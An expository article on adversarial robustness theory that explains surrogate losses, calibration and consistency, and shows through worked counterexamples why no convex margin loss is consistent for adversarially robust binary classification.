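# Why no convex margin loss is consistent for adversarially robust binary classification

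## What must a training loss guarantee when inputs can be perturbed?

Binary classification is the task of giving each input x, such as a medical scan, one of two labels y, +1 or −1. Most learning methods learn a score function f, which maps each input to a real number, and predict +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Here, a score of exactly 0 also gives −1. The error rate of f, or its classification risk, is the probability that f predicts the wrong label for a new example (x, y).

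Neural networks can have a very low error rate on unaltered inputs and still misclassify an input after a change too small for a person to notice. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives the example of a slightly altered picture of a dog that a network could take for a hand-blower, and notes the same weakness in text, speech and biological sequences. A low error rate on unaltered inputs is therefore not enough for a classifier that reads traffic signs or medical images.

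### The adversary

In the usual model, the adversary knows f and the true label y, and can replace x with any point x′ that satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. These points make up the perturbation ball around x, and ε is the perturbation radius. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change. For an image, it might be the largest change to any single pixel.

An example now counts as an error if its ball contains even one point that f puts in the wrong class:

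adversarial classification risk of f = probability that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has sign f(x′) ≠ y

Every x lies in its own ball, so the adversarial risk is never below the ordinary error rate. It can be much higher, because the adversary can force a mistake on x, whatever its true label, if the ball around x contains both points that f labels +1 and points that f labels −1. The data can also make some adversarial error unavoidable. If two inputs with opposite labels are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both balls. Since f gives the midpoint only one label, it must fail on at least one of the two inputs.

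An adversarial Bayes classifier is one that attains the lowest possible adversarial classification risk. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a classifier exists for any norm used to measure the perturbation.

### Why training minimizes something else

Finding the f with the fewest errors on the training data is hard. A small change to the parameters of f usually changes no prediction, so the number of errors stays constant until a prediction flips, and then it jumps. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Switching to another search method doesn't solve the problem, because the minimization is computationally intractable for many function classes of practical interest, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) recall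 in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The adversarial version is also intractable, according to Frank (2024) in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*.

Learning algorithms therefore minimize a stand-in, a surrogate loss. The common ones are margin losses, which depend only on the product α = y f(x). This product, the margin, is positive when f is right and negative when f is wrong, and its size reflects how far the score is from zero. Four margin losses recur below:

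- hinge loss, from support vector machines: φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0)
- logistic loss, from logistic regression: φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)), with the natural logarithm
- exponential loss, from the boosting method AdaBoost: φ(α) = e^(−α)
- squared loss, from least-squares regression: φ(α) = (1 − α)², which equals (y − f(x))² because y is +1 or −1

All four are convex, meaning that between any two points on the graph of φ, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. They are popular because, when the score is linear in the parameters, a convex φ makes the average loss convex in the parameters too, so efficient convex optimization methods apply. Neural network scores are not linear in the parameters, so this benefit is lost, but practitioners still train neural networks with convex losses.

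The average of φ(y f(x)) over the data distribution is the surrogate risk. To defend against perturbations, one takes the worst value in the ball before averaging:

adversarial surrogate risk of f = expected value of the largest φ(y f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

(If no largest value exists, we use the supremum instead.) Adversarial training, one of the most popular ways to build robust classifiers, means trying to make this quantity small.

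### Three points on a line

A small example shows how the four risks differ. Take three inputs on the real line, each with probability 1/3: −2 with label −1, and 0.3 and 2 with label +1. Let f(x) = x and ε = 0.5. Without an adversary, f labels all three correctly, so its error rate is 0. The adversary can move 0.3 down to −0.2, where f gives the wrong label. It can move −2 up only to −1.5 and 2 down only to 1.5, and f still labels both correctly. The adversarial classification risk is therefore 1/3.

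For the hinge loss, the clean margins are 2, 0.3 and 2, with losses 0, 0.7 and 0, and the surrogate risk is 0.7/3, or about 0.233. The worst margins in the three balls are 1.5, −0.2 and 1.5. They give losses 0, 1.2 and 0, and an adversarial surrogate risk of 0.4. The same calculation for every loss:

| Loss | Clean risk of f(x) = x | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 0 | 0.333 |
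| Hinge | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Logistic | 0.269 | 0.400 |
| Exponential | 0.337 | 0.556 |
| Squared | 0.830 | 1.980 |

The squared loss differs from the hinge, logistic and exponential losses because it rises again once the margin passes 1. The other three never increase as the margin grows, so the point in the ball with the highest loss is also the point closest to being misclassified. Around the input 2, the squared loss is largest at 2.5, which is deeper inside the correct class, so an adversary trying to raise it would move the input away from the boundary.

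The function f(x) = x + 0.85 is a better classifier for these data. It changes sign at −0.85, halfway between −2 and 0.3. Its worst margins are 0.65, 0.65 and 2.35, all positive, so its adversarial classification risk is 0 and it is an adversarial Bayes classifier. Any classifier of this shape whose boundary is at least −1.5 and less than −0.2 is one too. The adversarial hinge risk of f is about 0.233, and doubling its scores reduces that to 0.

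On these data, minimizing the adversarial hinge risk must lead to a robust classifier. Each of the three inputs has probability 1/3, and if the adversary can force a mistake on one of them, the hinge loss is at least 1 somewhere in the ball around that input. An adversarial hinge risk below 1/3 therefore means the adversary cannot force a mistake on any of them.

### Consistency

The argument in the last paragraph requires that the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake and that the surrogate risk can get close to 0. The exponential and squared losses are also at least 1 on every mistake, as is the logistic loss after division by log 2. But the surrogate risk often can't get close to 0. For example, suppose there is no adversary and the label is +1 with probability 0.6 at every input. The best possible error rate is 0.4, while the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.8, which f reaches by giving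 every input the score 1. The hinge risk then only guarantees an error rate of at most 0.8, which is useless because even a classifier that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 0.6.

So a useful guarantee has to compare each risk with its own lowest achievable value. It also has to apply to sequences of functions, because training produces one function after another, as Frank and Niles-Weed note in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, and because a best function may not exist. In the three-point example, the functions f_k(x) = k(x + 0.85), for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., drive the adversarial exponential risk towards 0, but no real-valued function attains 0 because e^(−α) is positive for every α. A minimizing sequence for a risk is a sequence of functions whose risk converges to the lowest achievable value, whether or not any function attains it.

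A margin loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, every minimizing sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk is also a minimizing sequence of the adversarial classification risk. Without an adversary (ε = 0), this is ordinary consistency.

The condition must hold for every distribution because whoever chooses the loss does not know the distribution of the data. The hinge loss meets it on the three points above, but failing on even one other distribution would make it inconsistent. The condition must also hold for every sequence that minimizes the surrogate risk, because that risk is the only signal available during training. If two sequences both push it to its minimum and only one ends in robust classifiers, the surrogate risk alone cannot distinguish them. So a loss is not consistent just because some minimizing sequence works.

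The functions in these sequences can be any measurable functions, and the risks are exact expectations, not sample averages. This setup removes two of the three sources of error that Bartlett and colleagues distinguish, the finite sample and the limited class of functions. Consistency concerns only the third, the surrogate loss itself, so more data or a larger network will not make an inconsistent loss consistent.

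### The theorem

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex margin loss φ is adversarially consistent for any ε > 0. That is, for each such φ and ε, there is a data distribution and a sequence of score functions for which the adversarial surrogate risk tends to its lowest achievable value but the adversarial classification risk does not. Their proof uses calibration, a condition on one input at a time that every consistent loss must satisfy and that every convex loss fails once there is an adversary.

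The result covers all four losses in the list. Some later papers assume that φ never increases and tends to 0 for large margins, which excludes the squared loss. Meunier and colleagues assume only that the margin loss is continuous, which is true of any convex function with finite values on the whole real line.

The theorem has content only if a score of 0 counts as a prediction of one of the two classes. Either class works; Meunier and colleagues choose +1, and the convention here is −1. But some work on adversarial losses, including Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), counts a score of 0 as an error for both labels. Under that rule, convex losses would fail even without an adversary, so the failure would come from the rule rather than from perturbations. Meunier and colleagues show this with a single input whose two labels are equally likely. A score of 0 then minimizes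 the surrogate risk of every convex margin loss, but its error rate would be 1, while any other score has an error rate of 1/2.

Assigning 0 to one fixed class removes the artefact. The hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses are then all consistent at ε = 0, and they become inconsistent only when the adversary can perturb the input.

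## Why are hinge, logistic and exponential losses consistent without an adversary?

When ε = 0, the loss on an example (x, y) depends on f only through f(x). Changing the score at one input does not affect the loss at any other input, so we can find the best function by choosing the best score at each input separately.

### One input at a time

Fix an input x. Its label is +1 with probability η(x), the label probability. A score of α = f(x) therefore has loss φ(α) with probability η(x) and loss φ(−α) the rest of the time. Its expected loss is the conditional risk

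C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

with η = η(x). The surrogate risk of f is the average of C(η(x), f(x)) over all inputs x.

Let C*(η) be the infimum of C(η, α) over all real α. No score at x can do better than C*(η(x)), so no function can have a surrogate risk below the average of C*(η(x)). But a function that is free to take any value at each x can get as close to that average as we like. For a given n, choose at every x a score whose conditional risk is within 1/n of C*(η(x)). The resulting function has a surrogate risk within 1/n of the average. Hence

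infimum over f of the average of C(η(x), f(x)) = average of C*(η(x))

The textbook chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* gives a proof for losses in general. The only delicate step is choosing the scores so that together they form a measurable function.

Steinwart (2007) called the condition behind this equality minimizability. It can fail when there is an adversary, because the losses at nearby inputs then depend on the values of f at some of the same points.

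### Standard calibration

The error rate splits up in the same way. A positive score at x predicts +1 and is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). Any other score predicts −1 and is wrong with probability η(x). Predicting the more likely label gives a conditional error of min(η, 1 − η), and predicting the less likely label adds |2η − 1|.

A margin loss φ is calibrated in the standard sense if, for every η and every tolerance ξ > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any score α with C(η, α) ≤ C*(η) + δ has a conditional error within ξ of the minimum.

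Since the conditional error has only two possible values, there is a simpler way to check this. For η ≠ 1/2, let C⁻(η) be the infimum of C(η, α) over the scores that predict the less likely label. Then φ is calibrated exactly when C⁻(η) > C*(η) for every η other than 1/2. In words, if we force the score to have the wrong sign, the conditional risk must stay a fixed distance above its minimum. (For a continuous φ, it makes no difference which label goes with a score of 0, because scores just above and just below 0 have almost the same conditional risk.)

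Calibration says nothing directly about sequences of functions or about averages over x. To get from one to the other, suppose that f has a surrogate risk r above the minimum. By minimizability, r is the average over x of C(η(x), f(x)) − C*(η(x)), and none of these differences is negative. Now pick a small number t > 0 and treat two kinds of input separately:

- Where |2η(x) − 1| ≥ t, one label is clearly more likely. On this range of η, the difference C⁻(η) − C*(η) is continuous and positive, so it is at least some m > 0. Every such input with the wrong predicted label adds at least m to the average, so these inputs have total probability at most r/m.
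- Where |2η(x) − 1| < t, the wrong label adds less than t to the conditional error, so these inputs together add less than t to the error rate.

The error rate of f therefore exceeds the best possible by at most r/m + t. Along a minimizing sequence, r tends to 0, and t can be as small as we like, so the excess error also tends to 0.

Calibration is also necessary for consistency. If it fails at some η ≠ 1/2, there is a sequence of scores with the wrong sign whose conditional risk tends to C*(η). On a distribution with a single input x and label probability η, the functions that assign these scores to x have surrogate risk tending to the minimum, but each predicts the less likely label. So for the ordinary error rate, calibration and consistency over all measurable functions are equivalent. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk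 Minimization*, proved that calibration-type conditions suffice for a family of convex losses, and Bartlett and colleagues proved the equivalence for every nonnegative margin loss. Steinwart extended the theory to other learning problems.

The words "over all measurable functions" matter. Suppose the inputs are 1, with probability 0.6 and label +1, and 10, with probability 0.4 and label −1. If f can take any value at each input, the lowest hinge risk is 0. Now allow only functions of the form f(x) = wx, which give both inputs the same sign unless w = 0. The best of them have w > 0 and are wrong only on the input 10, so their error rate is 0.4. But the hinge risk

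0.6 max(1 − w, 0) + 0.4 max(1 + 10w, 0)

is lowest at w = −0.1, where it equals 0.66 and the error rate is 0.6. The input 10 has such a large effect on the score that it outweighs the more probable input 1. The hinge loss is still calibrated, but minimizability fails, since the lowest risk within this class is 0.66 and the average of C*(η(x)) is 0. In a correction to their 2020 paper, *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama withdrew their statement that calibration always implies consistency, because minimizability need not hold for a restricted class of functions.

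### Why the slope at 0 decides

Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0, so checking calibration does not require computing C⁻ and C* at every η.

The reason is that 0 is where the predicted label changes, so what matters is which way the conditional risk falls as the score leaves 0. The derivative of C(η, α) with respect to α, taken at α = 0, is

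η φ′(0) − (1 − η) φ′(0) = (2η − 1) φ′(0)

Suppose that φ′(0) < 0 and η > 1/2. The derivative of C(η, α) with respect to α is then negative at α = 0, so some positive score has a lower conditional risk than 0. C(η, α) is also convex in α, because it is a weighted sum of two convex functions. Since it is decreasing at 0, it must be greater than C(η, 0) at every negative α. The lowest conditional risk among scores that are not positive is therefore C(η, 0) = φ(0), which is strictly greater than C*(η). For η < 1/2, the same argument works with the signs of the scores reversed.

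If φ′(0) = 0, the derivative is 0 and a score of 0 minimizes the conditional risk for every η. Minimizing the loss then doesn't show which label is more likely. If φ′(0) > 0, the conditional risk falls as the score moves from 0 toward the less likely label.

A kink at 0 is a subtler problem. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. This loss is strictly convex, always decreasing and much like the exponential loss in shape, but its slope is −2 just to the left of 0 and −1 just to the right. Suppose η = 0.6 and the score rises from 0 to a small h > 0. The loss on the label +1 falls by about h, while the loss on the label −1 rises by about 2h, so the conditional risk changes by about −0.6h + 0.8h = 0.2h. Lowering the score from 0 to −h changes the risk by about 1.2h − 0.4h = 0.8h. Both moves increase the risk, so the minimizing score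 is 0, which predicts −1 and has a conditional error of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The minimizing score is 0 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3.

The hinge loss has a kink too, but at a margin of 1, where the predicted label does not change. Moving the kink to 0 gives φ(α) = max(−α, 0), and the function f(x) = 0 then has a surrogate risk of 0 under every distribution.

The hinge and exponential losses have slope −1 at 0, the logistic loss has slope −1/2 and the squared loss has slope −2. All four are differentiable at 0 with negative slope, so they are calibrated and hence consistent when ε = 0.

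### The minimizing scores

We can also find the best score for each loss directly. For the hinge loss and a score α between −1 and 1, 1 − α and 1 + α are both nonnegative, so taking the maximum with 0 changes neither, and the conditional risk is the straight line 1 − (2η − 1)α. If η > 1/2, this risk falls until α = 1. Beyond 1, the loss on the label +1 stays at 0 and the loss on the label −1 keeps growing, so the minimum is at α = 1 when 1/2 < η < 1.

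For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of C(η, α) to zero gives η e^(−α) = (1 − η) e^α, or e^(2α) = η/(1 − η). For the logistic loss, the same step gives η/(1 + e^α) = (1 − η) e^α/(1 + e^α), or e^α = η/(1 − η). The logistic score is therefore twice the exponential score. For the squared loss, the equation is linear and its solution is α = 2η − 1.

| Loss | Minimizing score, 0 < η < 1, η ≠ 1/2 | Score at η = 0.8 | C*(0.8) | Conditional risk of score 0 |
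|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | ½ log 4 ≈ 0.693 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 |

Every minimizing score is positive when η > 1/2 and negative when η < 1/2, as calibration requires, but the sizes of the scores differ greatly between losses. One can recover η from the logistic, exponential or squared score; for the logistic loss, η = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). The hinge score is 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.95, so it gives little information about how confident a prediction should be. Zhang considers this a serious drawback of support vector machines.

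At η = 1, the logistic and exponential losses have no minimizing score, because their conditional risk keeps falling towards 0 as the score grows.

As η increases past 1/2, the hinge score jumps from −1 to 1, while the other three pass smoothly through 0. At η = 0.51, the logistic score is only about 0.04. Without an adversary, only the sign of the score affects the error rate, so a score of 0.04 is as good as a score of 4.

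### How fast the error falls

Consistency means that the excess error tends to 0, but it doesn't guarantee a rate. For a calibrated convex loss, the same comparison at each input also gives a rate. If f predicts the less likely label at x, its conditional surrogate risk is at least φ(0), so it exceeds the minimum by at least φ(0) − C*(η). Its conditional error exceeds the minimum possible error by |2η − 1|.

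For the hinge loss, C*(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η) and φ(0) = 1, so the surrogate excess is at least 1 − 2 min(η, 1 − η), which is exactly |2η − 1|. Averaging over x gives

excess error rate ≤ excess hinge risk

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value. In the earlier example where the label is +1 with probability 0.6 at every input, the lowest hinge risk is 0.8 and the lowest error rate is 0.4, so a hinge risk of 0.85 now guarantees an error rate of at most 0.45.

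For the exponential loss, C*(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). With θ = |2η − 1|, the surrogate excess at an input with the wrong label is at least 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is never less than θ²/2. Averaging, and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, gives

excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess exponential risk)

Zhang obtains the same bound for the logistic loss. Because of the square root, an excess risk of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.2 for the exponential loss, compared with at most 0.02 for the hinge loss.

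Most of this difference is real, not a weakness of the proof. Bartlett and colleagues showed that for any θ between 0 and 1, some distributions and functions have an excess error of θ and an excess exponential risk as close as we like to 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is about θ²/2 for small θ. The bad cases have label probabilities close to 1/2, where predicting the wrong label adds little to the exponential risk. If η(x) is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 at every input, then |2η(x) − 1| is at least 0.6 everywhere. For θ of at least 0.6, the ratio of θ to 1 − √(1 − θ²) is at most 0.6/0.2 = 3. The excess error is then at most three times the excess exponential risk, so an excess risk of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.06.

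### When both labels are equally likely

At η = 1/2, the conditional risk is the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). Since 0 is the midpoint of α and −α, convexity gives

C(1/2, α) = ½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) ≥ φ(0) = C(1/2, 0)

So a score of 0 is a minimizer for every convex φ. It is the only minimizer for the logistic, exponential and squared losses, while for the hinge loss every score from −1 to 1 is a minimizer.

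When η = 1/2, the slope at 0 doesn't determine the sign of the score, because (2η − 1) φ′(0) is 0 whatever the value of φ′(0). The scores a minimizing sequence gives x may keep alternating between tiny positive and tiny negative values. Without an adversary this doesn't affect the error, since the conditional error is 1/2 for either label. It increases the error only when an adversary can move x between nearby points whose tiny scores have opposite signs.

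## Which classifiers show that every convex loss fails?

To prove the theorem, for each ε > 0 we need a data distribution and a minimizing sequence of its adversarial surrogate risk whose adversarial classification risk does not approach its minimum. A distribution whose labels are pure noise is enough. For the sequence, we take functions whose scores shrink towards 0 but keep opposite signs at nearby points.

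### The lowest risk when both labels are equally likely

When η = 1/2, a score of 0 minimizes the conditional risk of every convex loss. The conditional risk of that score is φ(0), so

C*(1/2) = φ(0)

The proof uses convexity for this equality and for the continuity of φ, and for nothing else. For the four losses, the conditional risk at η = 1/2 is:

| Loss | C(1/2, α) | C*(1/2) = φ(0) |
|---|---|---|
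| Hinge | max(1, (1 + α)/2, (1 − α)/2) | 1 |
| Logistic | log(e^(α/2) + e^(−α/2)) | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Exponential | (e^α + e^(−α))/2 | 1 |
| Squared | 1 + α² | 1 |

Moving the score slightly above or below 0 raises the conditional risk only slightly. With the squared loss, for example, the scores 0.01 and −0.01 both have a conditional risk of 1.0001. The counterexample relies on this, and for the usual kind of loss it is the only way adversarial consistency can fail. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a nonnegative, continuous loss that never increases and tends to 0 for large margins is adversarially consistent whenever C*(1/2) < φ(0).

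### Two classes with the same distribution

The simplest counterexample comes from Frank and Niles-Weed, who adapted it from Meunier and colleagues. Let x be uniform on a ball of radius R = ε/2 around the origin, and let the label be a fair coin flip independent of x. Both classes then have the same distribution, and η(x) = 1/2 everywhere. Any two points in the ball are at most 2R = ε apart, so the adversary can move any input to the position of any other.

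We first need the lowest achievable value of each risk. When the labels are fair coin flips, no classifier can have an error rate below 1/2, even without an adversary. A classifier that predicts the same label everywhere has an error rate of 1/2, and an adversary can't raise it because moving the input doesn't change the prediction. The lowest adversarial classification risk is therefore 1/2.

The adversarial surrogate risk is never below the ordinary surrogate risk, which is at least C*(1/2) = φ(0) here. The function f(x) = 0 has loss φ(0) on every example, wherever the adversary moves the input, so the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is φ(0).

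Now consider the functions

f_n(x) = 1/n if x = 0, and −1/n otherwise

for n = 1, 2, 3, ... If the true label is +1, the adversary moves the input to any point other than the centre, where f_n predicts −1. If the true label is −1, the adversary moves the input to the centre, where f_n predicts +1. The adversary can do both because it knows the label before it chooses the perturbation. It succeeds on every example, so the adversarial classification risk of f_n is 1 for every n.

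The surrogate risk behaves quite differently. Whichever label an example has, the margin is 1/n at some points within reach and −1/n at others. The largest loss is therefore the larger of φ(1/n) and φ(−1/n). For the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses this is φ(−1/n), and since it is the same for every example,

adversarial surrogate risk of f_n = φ(−1/n)

Because φ is continuous, the adversarial surrogate risk of f_n tends to φ(0), the lowest achievable value, as n grows. So the functions f_n are a minimizing sequence for this risk, but their adversarial classification risk stays at 1, twice the best possible. If φ increases near 0, the larger loss is φ(1/n), which also tends to φ(0). This proves the theorem for every convex margin loss and, since we can set R = ε/2 for any ε > 0, for every perturbation radius.

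The numbers for the four losses are:

| Adversarial risk of f_n | n = 10 | n = 100 | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Exponential | 1.105 | 1.010 | 1 |
| Squared | 1.21 | 1.020 | 1 |
| Classification error | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Testing f_n on unaltered inputs would not reveal the problem. The centre has probability 0, so f_n predicts −1 on almost every unaltered input. Its error rate is then 1/2, the best possible for these data.

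The surrogate risk can even be lower for the function with the higher adversarial classification risk. The constant function −0.1 has an adversarial classification risk of 1/2 and an adversarial exponential risk of about 1.0050. The function f_1000 has a lower adversarial exponential risk, about 1.0010, but its adversarial classification risk is 1 because the adversary can make it fail on every example.

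The example also rules out any adversarial version of the error bounds for ordinary classification. Without an adversary, an excess hinge risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01. Here f_100 has an excess adversarial hinge risk of 0.01 but an excess adversarial error of 0.5. As n grows, the excess risk shrinks but the excess error does not, so no bound that tends to 0 with the excess surrogate risk can hold for every distribution. Under mild assumptions, Zhong reaches a similar conclusion for most of the restricted function classes that people use in practice.

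### The version with a single input

The original example of Meunier and colleagues is even smaller. All the probability is on one input x, and its two labels are equally likely. The functions are

f_n(x) = −1/n, and f_n(u) = 1/n for every u ≠ x

This construction only requires the perturbation ball around x to contain at least one other point. If the label is +1, the adversary leaves x in place, and f_n predicts −1. If the label is −1, the adversary moves x to another point, and f_n predicts +1. The error is again 1 for every n, and the surrogate risk is the larger of φ(1/n) and φ(−1/n), so the table for the ball also applies here.

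Meunier and colleagues use this example to show that convex losses fail adversarial calibration. To define that condition, replace the conditional risk at x by its worst-case version:

η × (largest φ(f(x′))) + (1 − η) × (largest φ(−f(x′)))

where each maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The two maxima can occur at different points.

The infimum of this quantity over all functions f is still C*(η). It can't be lower, because x belongs to its own ball, so each maximum is at least the loss at x. A function that is constant on the ball has the same loss at every point of it, so we can choose the constant to get as close to C*(η) as we like. By the same argument, the lowest worst-case conditional error is min(η, 1 − η), as it is without an adversary.

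A loss is adversarially calibrated if, at every x and for every η, the worst-case conditional error is close to min(η, 1 − η) whenever the worst-case conditional risk is close enough to C*(η). At η = 1/2, the worst-case conditional risk of the functions f_n tends to C*(1/2), but their worst-case conditional error is 1 rather than 1/2. So no convex loss is adversarially calibrated.

Inconsistency follows at once, because the worst-case conditional risk at x is the adversarial surrogate risk for data that consist of x alone.

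In this version, the adversary sometimes has to move x to a place where no data occur, which the definition of adversarial risk allows. The failure also occurs when the data are uniformly distributed on a ball. That distribution has a density, so the failure does not depend on putting all the probability on one point.

### How contrived is the counterexample?

A loss is inconsistent if it fails on even one distribution. But Frank calls the one in the known counterexample "atypical", so it is worth checking which of its unusual features are necessary for the failure.

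The isolated value at the centre is not necessary. Suppose x is uniform on the interval from −R to R, the labels are again coin flips, ε = 2R, and f_n(x) = x/n. This is a linear function whose slope shrinks as n grows. The interval from x − ε to x + ε contains both positive and negative numbers for every x in the data, so the adversary can still force an error on every example. For the hinge loss, the worst point for the label +1 is x − ε, with loss 1 − (x − ε)/n, and the worst point for the label −1 is x + ε, with loss 1 + (x + ε)/n. The average of the two is

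1 + ε/n

which tends to the lowest achievable value, 1. So even continuous functions, and a model class as simple as the linear functions on a line, contain a sequence that fails.

The adversary doesn't have to be strong enough to move an input across the whole data set. Suppose x is still uniform on the interval from −R to R, but ε is arbitrarily small. Let f_n be 1/n at every multiple of ε and −1/n everywhere else. Each interval from x − ε to x + ε contains both a multiple of ε and points that are not multiples of ε, so the surrogate risk is still φ(−1/n) and the adversarial error is still 1. In higher dimensions, a sufficiently fine grid can replace the multiples of ε.

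The coin flips matter more. If the data again lie in the ball with R = ε/2, but the label is +1 with probability 0.51 at every input, the lowest adversarial logistic risk is C*(0.51) ≈ 0.69295. When f takes both signs in the perturbation ball around x, the adversarial logistic loss at x is at least φ(0) ≈ 0.69315 for either label, so the conditional risk there exceeds the minimum by at least 0.0002. The same bound holds when f gives the whole perturbation ball the less likely label. The probability of such inputs must therefore go to zero as the risk approaches its minimum, so minimizing the logistic loss does lead to robust classifiers on this distribution.

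But the guarantee is very weak. For large n, the functions f_n have an excess logistic risk only just above 0.0002, and the adversary still makes them fail on every example. For the hinge loss, the corresponding gap is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, a hundred times as large. So the failure in this example is permanent only when the labels are exactly tied, and with a near-tie the surrogate risk must get extremely close to its minimum before we can conclude anything about robustness.

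### Why the exact minimizers look safe

On the coin-flip data with R = ε/2, the function f(x) = 0 minimizes both adversarial risks. Its surrogate risk is φ(0), and its classification risk is 1/2 because it predicts −1 everywhere. The functions f_n converge to f and differ from it by at most 1/n, but each has an adversarial classification risk of 1.

If we looked only at exact minimizers, we would find nothing wrong with the usual losses. When φ is convex and has a negative slope at 0, every exact minimizer of the adversarial surrogate risk on these data is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. To see why, let s = −φ′(0), which is positive. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so

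φ(α) ≥ φ(0) − sα for every α

Suppose the perturbation ball around x contains a point with score a > 0 and another with score b ≤ 0. If the label is +1, the adversary can move x to the point with score b, where the loss is φ(b) ≥ φ(0) − sb. If the label is −1, it can move x to the point with score a, where the loss is φ(−a) ≥ φ(0) + sa. The labels are equally likely, so the worst-case conditional risk at x is at least

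φ(0) + s(a − b)/2

which is greater than φ(0). At every other input, it is at least φ(0), because no function can do better than C*(1/2). So if such mixed balls had positive total probability, the surrogate risk of f would exceed φ(0), and f would not be a minimizer.

An exact minimizer must therefore predict a single label throughout the ball around almost every input. The adversary then can't change the prediction, and the adversarial classification risk is 1/2. For the hinge loss, every constant function with a value from −1 to 1 is an exact minimizer. For the logistic, exponential and squared losses, an exact minimizer must be 0 throughout the ball around almost every input, since 0 is the only score that minimizes the conditional risk at η = 1/2.

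The same calculation shows that the surrogate penalty for having both signs in a ball depends on the sizes of the scores and vanishes as they approach 0. For f_n, this penalty is at least s/n, with equality for the hinge loss. The classification penalty, however, is 1/2 no matter how close together the two scores are. A training procedure that lowers the surrogate risk without reaching the exact minimum can therefore remove nearly all of the surrogate penalty and none of the classification penalty.

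Without an adversary, we can determine whether a loss is consistent by checking only minimizers, not minimizing sequences. Frank and Niles-Weed show that a loss is consistent in this setting exactly when every minimizer of the surrogate risk also minimizes the error rate, provided that we allow scores of +∞ and −∞ so that minimizers exist.

With an adversary, the sign of f at one point affects the error on every input within ε of it, so tiny scores of mixed sign can now increase the error.

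### How to count a score of 0

Although the scores in the counterexample approach 0, the failure doesn't depend on which label a score of 0 gets, because f_n takes only the values 1/n and −1/n. Under any convention, the adversarial classification risk of f_n is 1, and the lowest achievable risk is 1/2 because the constant function 1 attains it.

The convention does matter at ε = 0, and so for whether we can blame the adversary:

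| A score of 0 counts as | Without an adversary (ε = 0) | With an adversary (ε > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| an error for both labels | every convex loss fails | every convex loss fails |
| a prediction of one fixed label | convex losses with a negative slope at 0 are consistent | every convex loss fails |

Under the first convention, the function f(x) = 0 fails at ε = 0 on a single input with two equally likely labels. Unlike the functions f_n, it minimizes the surrogate risk exactly.

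The second convention is more informative because the usual losses are consistent at ε = 0 and fail only under attack, so the perturbations must cause the failure. It also reflects the fact that a classifier outputs one of two labels. Without an adversary, the label it outputs at x can't be wrong for both possible true labels.

Under the second convention, the classification error is no longer a margin loss. At a score of 0, the product y f(x) is 0 for both labels, but the prediction is an error for only one of them. According to Meunier and colleagues, Steinwart states that the classification error is not a margin loss, while Bartlett and colleagues do not specify how to treat 0.

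Bao and colleagues, among others, used the first convention in their work on adversarial calibration. Meunier and colleagues argue that the convention can lead to inaccurate results about consistency, and note that papers at prominent conferences have contradicted one another on the subject. So when a paper reports that a convex loss fails in the adversarial setting, it helps to check whether the same loss would pass under the paper's definitions at ε = 0.

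## Why is it no longer enough to check the loss at each point separately?

In the coin-flip examples, a single input reveals the problem, because η(x) = 1/2 there and every convex loss fails adversarial calibration. Without an adversary, a convex loss can be trusted if η(x) is never 1/2. This check is not enough with an adversary, because every convex loss can then fail even on data with no label noise, where η(x) is always 0 or 1.

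### One score affects many inputs

With an adversary, the value f(z) affects the loss at every input within ε of z. If two inputs are at most 2ε apart, their perturbation balls overlap, and f has only one value at each point of the overlap. If the inputs have opposite labels, a high score there lowers the loss on one and raises it on the other.

The adversarial surrogate risk is still an average over inputs, but it averages the worst-case conditional risk at each x. We can no longer minimize this average by minimizing the risk at each x separately, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) point out in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. The best function for the ball around one input may be a bad one for the ball around its neighbour. The average of the separate infima is therefore only a lower bound on the lowest achievable risk. Minimizability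 means that the two are equal, and under attack they can differ greatly.

### What adversarial calibration can detect

A loss is adversarially calibrated if, for the ball around each point considered separately, a near-minimal worst-case conditional risk guarantees a near-minimal worst-case conditional error. Every adversarially consistent loss must be calibrated, because a loss that fails this condition at some point x and label probability η is inconsistent on data that consist of x alone with that label probability.

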